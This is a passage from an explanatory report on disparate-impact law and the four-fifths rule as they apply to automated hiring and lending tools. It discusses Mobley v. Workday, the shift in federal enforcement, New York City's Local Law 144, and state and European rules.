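The trial judge had found no prima facie case. The First Circuit reversed that ruling because chance could not plausibly explain the disparity and the four-fifths rule did not override that evidence. The court also rejected the city's argument that the gap had to be practically significant. It thought nobody could define practical significance precisely, and that requiring statistical significance would already keep out most small impacts, because proving them takes larger samples than plaintiffs usually have.

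The significance test assumes independent results, and these weren't fully independent because many of the same officers took the drug test year after year. But with a z of 7, the true standard error would have to be more than three and a half times the calculated one to make the result statistically insignificant.

The refusal to consider size is harder to assess. The facts of *Jones* favor it, because a one-point gap in pass rates meant that Black officers were more than four times as likely to face losing their jobs. But the court's reasoning would apply equally to the 100,000-applicant example, where the gap is also one point but the rejection rates are 50% and 51%. Other courts have been less willing to ignore size. In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), the Fifth Circuit called a 4.5-point gap trivial, which is hard to reconcile with *Jones*.

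Although the officers won on the statistics, that did not decide the case. In 2016 the First Circuit agreed with the city that the hair test was job related, but it sent the case back on the third legal step, where the officers had proposed following a positive hair test with a series of urine tests.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

*Mobley v. Workday*, now before a federal court in San Francisco, raises the same questions about hiring software on a much larger scale. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got none of them, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

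Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue. Workday isn't the employer, so she relied on the allegation that it acted as its customers' agent, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. Employers configure the software differently, so its effect may vary among them. Lin, quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, reasoned that such differences don't defeat a prima facie case if statistics can prove the net impact of a unified policy. Her reasoning supports pooling results across employers, but pooling can hide opposing effects. In the earlier example, a tool favoured Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavoured them for finance jobs,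 and the net impact was zero.

The statistical evidence on age looks thin so far. On November 10, 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's arguments, on which the court has not yet ruled:

- The data that the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyze age.
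- The expert declined to give an opinion on causation.
- For most of those who joined, there is no evidence that the challenged features ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

Nobody can calculate a selection rate for older applicants because the applicants' ages are missing. The plaintiffs could estimate age from graduation dates, but the estimates would contain errors, as estimates of race from names and addresses do. Even with exact ages, the four-fifths rule would have no official standing here, because the Uniform Guidelines exclude age discrimination.

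The comparison of employers is weaker than it sounds because nearly everyone who joins a lawsuit over rejection has been rejected, with or without the software. A useful comparison would include younger applicants too. Suppose employers that used the features interviewed 20% of younger and 14% of older applicants, while other employers interviewed 20% and 18%. The impact ratios would be 0.70 and 0.90, which would suggest that the features widened the gap. If both ratios were 0.90, the features would probably not be the cause.

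If the data existed, even a small gap in offer rates would be statistically significant. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting system in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, with a million applications from each of two groups, a gap of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be significant. The First Circuit's assurance that large samples are rare does not hold for a case of this size.

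In June 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The career-break rule in the warehouse example is one such indicator. On September 14, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

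Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027. A later appeal could still end the age claim. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

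### How federal agencies changed course

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, when Workday first tried to have the case dismissed. The agency cited its May 2023 guidance on algorithms and adverse impact, in which it had told employers they could be responsible for a vendor's tool. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency has since deleted the guidance. It did so in January 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office.

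On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority and review their pending cases. That September, the Associated Press reported on an internal EEOC memo instructing staff to close their remaining disparate-impact complaints. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on recipients of federal money.

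In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's reading of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on June 9 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the EEOC's approach, including the Guidelines, was unconstitutional. On July 31 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, issued the rule that dropped the Guidelines from its regulations.

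By October the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review. Law360 described the agency as close to withdrawing them, but the rescission was not yet final. Each agency that adopted the Guidelines published its own copy, so a withdrawal by the EEOC alone would leave the copies in the Labor and Justice Departments' regulations in place.

Two other EEOC votes, which are easy to confuse with this one, did not repeal the four-fifths rule. On June 30 the agency rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, and it has also voted to rescind separate guidance on arrest and conviction records.

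### The Justice Department's argument

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact tempts employers to adjust their decisions by race, because they may be liable if one racial group does worse. It reasons that since the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government can't pressure employers to do so either. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven threw out its promotion exams because of their racial results.

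The office doesn't conclude that Congress's 1991 amendments are invalid. It reads them narrowly, as a way to detect employers who are probably discriminating on purpose, and sets three limits:

1. An employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Tests and diploma requirements are presumptively job related.
2. The complainant must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, beginning with specific facts in the complaint.
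3. The complainant must prove that an alternative with less impact would work equally well, taking cost into account.

The second limit matters most for the statistics. Suppose Black applicants pass a screen at 82% of the white rate, with a p-value of 0.005, like group B in the 1,000-applicant example. A complainant would still have to rule out causes outside the screen, such as which jobs people applied for. Analysts should do that anyway, but it requires records that applicants rarely have when they file a complaint.

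The opinion's detailed criticism of the Guidelines concerns validation. The office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the type of study, and argues that the statute doesn't justify such a burden. The opinion doesn't analyze the four-fifths rule. The office does claim that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, and uses this claim to argue that the Guidelines bring race into nearly every decision. But under section 4D, agencies normally disregard ratios above 0.80, so the argument is stronger against a pure significance test in a large pool than against the four-fifths rule.

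The office also treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if it is meant to alter racial balance. On that view, a vendor that reweights a model to raise Black applicants' impact ratio could be breaking the law even though the new model treats identical applications the same. An employer could then face legal trouble either for a low ratio or for correcting it, though the office's other limits would make the low ratio much less risky.

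### The former officials' reply

On July 1, 2026, former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) sets out their main arguments.

They point out that Title VII has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that those words don't depend on motive. They object that the office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and neglects how the majority reconciled the statute's two prohibitions. The office also draws on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about race and congressional districts, which they consider too different to govern hiring. They say the office offers no evidence that disparate impact rules pressure employers to make decisions based on race.

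The reply is strongest on job-relatedness. The office presumes that high-school graduation requirements and aptitude tests are job related, but the Supreme Court struck down those same requirements in *Griggs*. Duke Power would probably win under that presumption, unless its history of segregation were enough to make it lose. The presumption also fits poorly with the 1991 amendments, which put the burden of persuasion at the second step on the employer.

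The pressure is real, and the reply goes too far if it suggests otherwise. Vendors train models to reach a ratio of 0.80, and New Haven discarded its exam results. Whether such a response amounts to racial discrimination probably depends on what the employer changed and when.

### Whom the opinion binds

Federal agencies treat the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions as binding, but courts don't. Husch Blackwell explains that such an opinion can't amend Title VII or override Supreme Court precedent, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can go to court after receiving a right-to-sue notice, even if the agency doesn't pursue the case. States can also enforce their own laws.

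An employer that stops checking its software because of the Justice Department's opinion is taking a risk. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, but that protection doesn't extend to Justice Department opinions. The opinion also doesn't cover the age discrimination law, which is the basis for the claim the 15,000 people in *Mobley* have joined.

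Private lawsuits, however, are an imperfect substitute for federal enforcement. An agency can demand an employer's records before anyone has proved anything, whereas an applicant usually sees only a rejection email. The former officials call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" against unjustified automated barriers, but enforcement that depends on applicants discovering disparities themselves will probably miss many tools.

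Rescinding the Guidelines would change less in court. Judges already treat the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, and they could keep consulting it. They have used the threshold of two standard deviations for decades, though no regulation requires it.

### The Supreme Court's school admissions case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. Parents in Maryland allege that a school district designed its admissions policy for four selective middle schools to reduce the number of Asian American students, according to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026). The policy doesn't mention race. The lower courts ruled against the parents because Asian American students weren't underrepresented among those admitted relative to their share of applicants.

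The Court will decide whether people who challenge such a policy as intentional discrimination must first show that kind of impact on their group as a whole. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that they shouldn't have to, because the lower court's approach permits deliberate discrimination as long as the group's share of places stays high enough.

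The lower courts' measure is closely related to the impact ratio. A group's share of admissions divided by its share of applications equals its selection rate divided by the overall selection rate. In the 1,000-applicant example, group B has 40% of the applicants and 35.3% of the selections, and both calculations give 0.88.

A measure like this compares groups under one policy and can't show the effect of changing the policy. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are Asian American and there are 200 places. The old policy gave Asian American applicants 110 places, and the new one gives them 84. They are 40% of applicants and still get 42% of the places, so the measure shows no harm, although 26 fewer of them got in. Comparing the two policies on the same applicants would show the loss.

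This is a constitutional case about a public school system, so it won't directly decide whether Title VII allows disparate impact claims against employers. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could still affect employment law. If plaintiffs don't need to show a group-wide impact, an applicant might challenge a model that a public employer had retrained to help another group, even if the applicant's own group still had the highest selection rate.

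### Credit after the effects test

The federal rules have changed further in credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had long recognized an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the test, and it has since done so. That took away lenders' main federal reason to calculate an impact ratio.

Private plaintiffs have a weaker position in lending than in employment. Unlike Title VII, the credit statute doesn't describe disparate impact claims in its text, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it allows them. The statute also protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid, so a plaintiff who persuaded a court that the CFPB had misread the law might still lose.

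Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under that act by five votes to four. It also required "robust causality", so a plaintiff can't rely on a statistical disparity alone. A mortgage applicant who found an impact ratio of 0.75 would have to show that a particular policy, such as a minimum credit score, caused it. State law can go further, as the Massachusetts settlement with Earnest showed.

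### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, still applies regardless of what federal agencies do. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios, and notify candidates who live in the city.

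For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes the impact ratio as under the Guidelines. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the whole sample's median.

In the model from the earlier table of cut-offs, groups A and B have average scores of 60 and 55, with a standard deviation of 10. If the groups are the same size, the median score is 57.5. About 59.9% of group A and 40.1% of group B score higher, so the published ratio would be 0.67. An employer that rejects only people below 40 has an actual ratio of 0.95, and one that accepts only people above 70 has a ratio of 0.42, but both could publish 0.67. Using the median prevents a vendor from choosing a flattering cut-off, but the resulting ratio may not reflect any employer's actual decisions.

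The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and still comply, but using a tool without an audit is a violation even if the tool is fair. It also doesn't require a significance test or a confidence interval, so readers can't easily tell whether a ratio of 0.75 reflects the tool or a small sample unless the published counts are large enough to check. The required audit covers race, ethnicity and sex but not age or disability, so it wouldn't have addressed the age claim in *Mobley*.

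Few employers seem to publish the audits and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A company that lets recruiters overrule the software may conclude that it has nothing to audit.

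The incentives favour that conclusion. A published ratio of 0.70 gives a rejected applicant free evidence for the first step of a lawsuit. Not publishing can bring a civil penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but only if the city notices the omission.

In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations of New York City's law on automated hiring tools among 32 companies. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the same companies and found one problem. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. Employers with poor results also have the most reason not to publish them, so the published ratios probably make the tools in use look fairer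 than they are.

### State rules without a number

California, where the 80% figure originated, still has it in its employment regulations, which adopt the 1978 Uniform Guidelines by reference. A federal rescission of the guidelines probably wouldn't change that by itself. State rules on automated decision systems that took effect on October 1, 2025 require employers to keep the systems' data for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but they let a court consider whether the employer tested, how recently, how well, and what it did about the results. An employer that ran a good test but ignored a ratio of 0.60 might get less protection from the test than it expects.

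New Jersey wrote disparate impact into its civil rights regulations in December 2025, covering automated tools in employment, housing and lending. In Illinois, an amendment in force since January 1, 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. It doesn't require an audit or define how large an effect must be to count as discriminatory, so the parties will presumably argue over the same ratios and p-values as in federal court.

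Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, required companies to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" and to assess the impact of high-risk systems, but it set no ratio. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer there therefore can't answer an unfavourable ratio by blaming the software.

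### Europe's "particular disadvantage"

The European Union's equivalent of adverse impact is indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral practice puts a group at a "particular disadvantage" without justification. No directive sets a ratio. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that this gap was large enough on its own, but said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but accepted the government's justification.

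British law still uses the same test. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic candidates had passed a civil service exam at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and the odds that this was due to chance were less than one in 1,000. The UK Supreme Court held that candidates didn't have to explain why their group did worse. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk and requires developers to examine their data for possible bias, but doesn't specify which statistic to calculate or what result would be too low.
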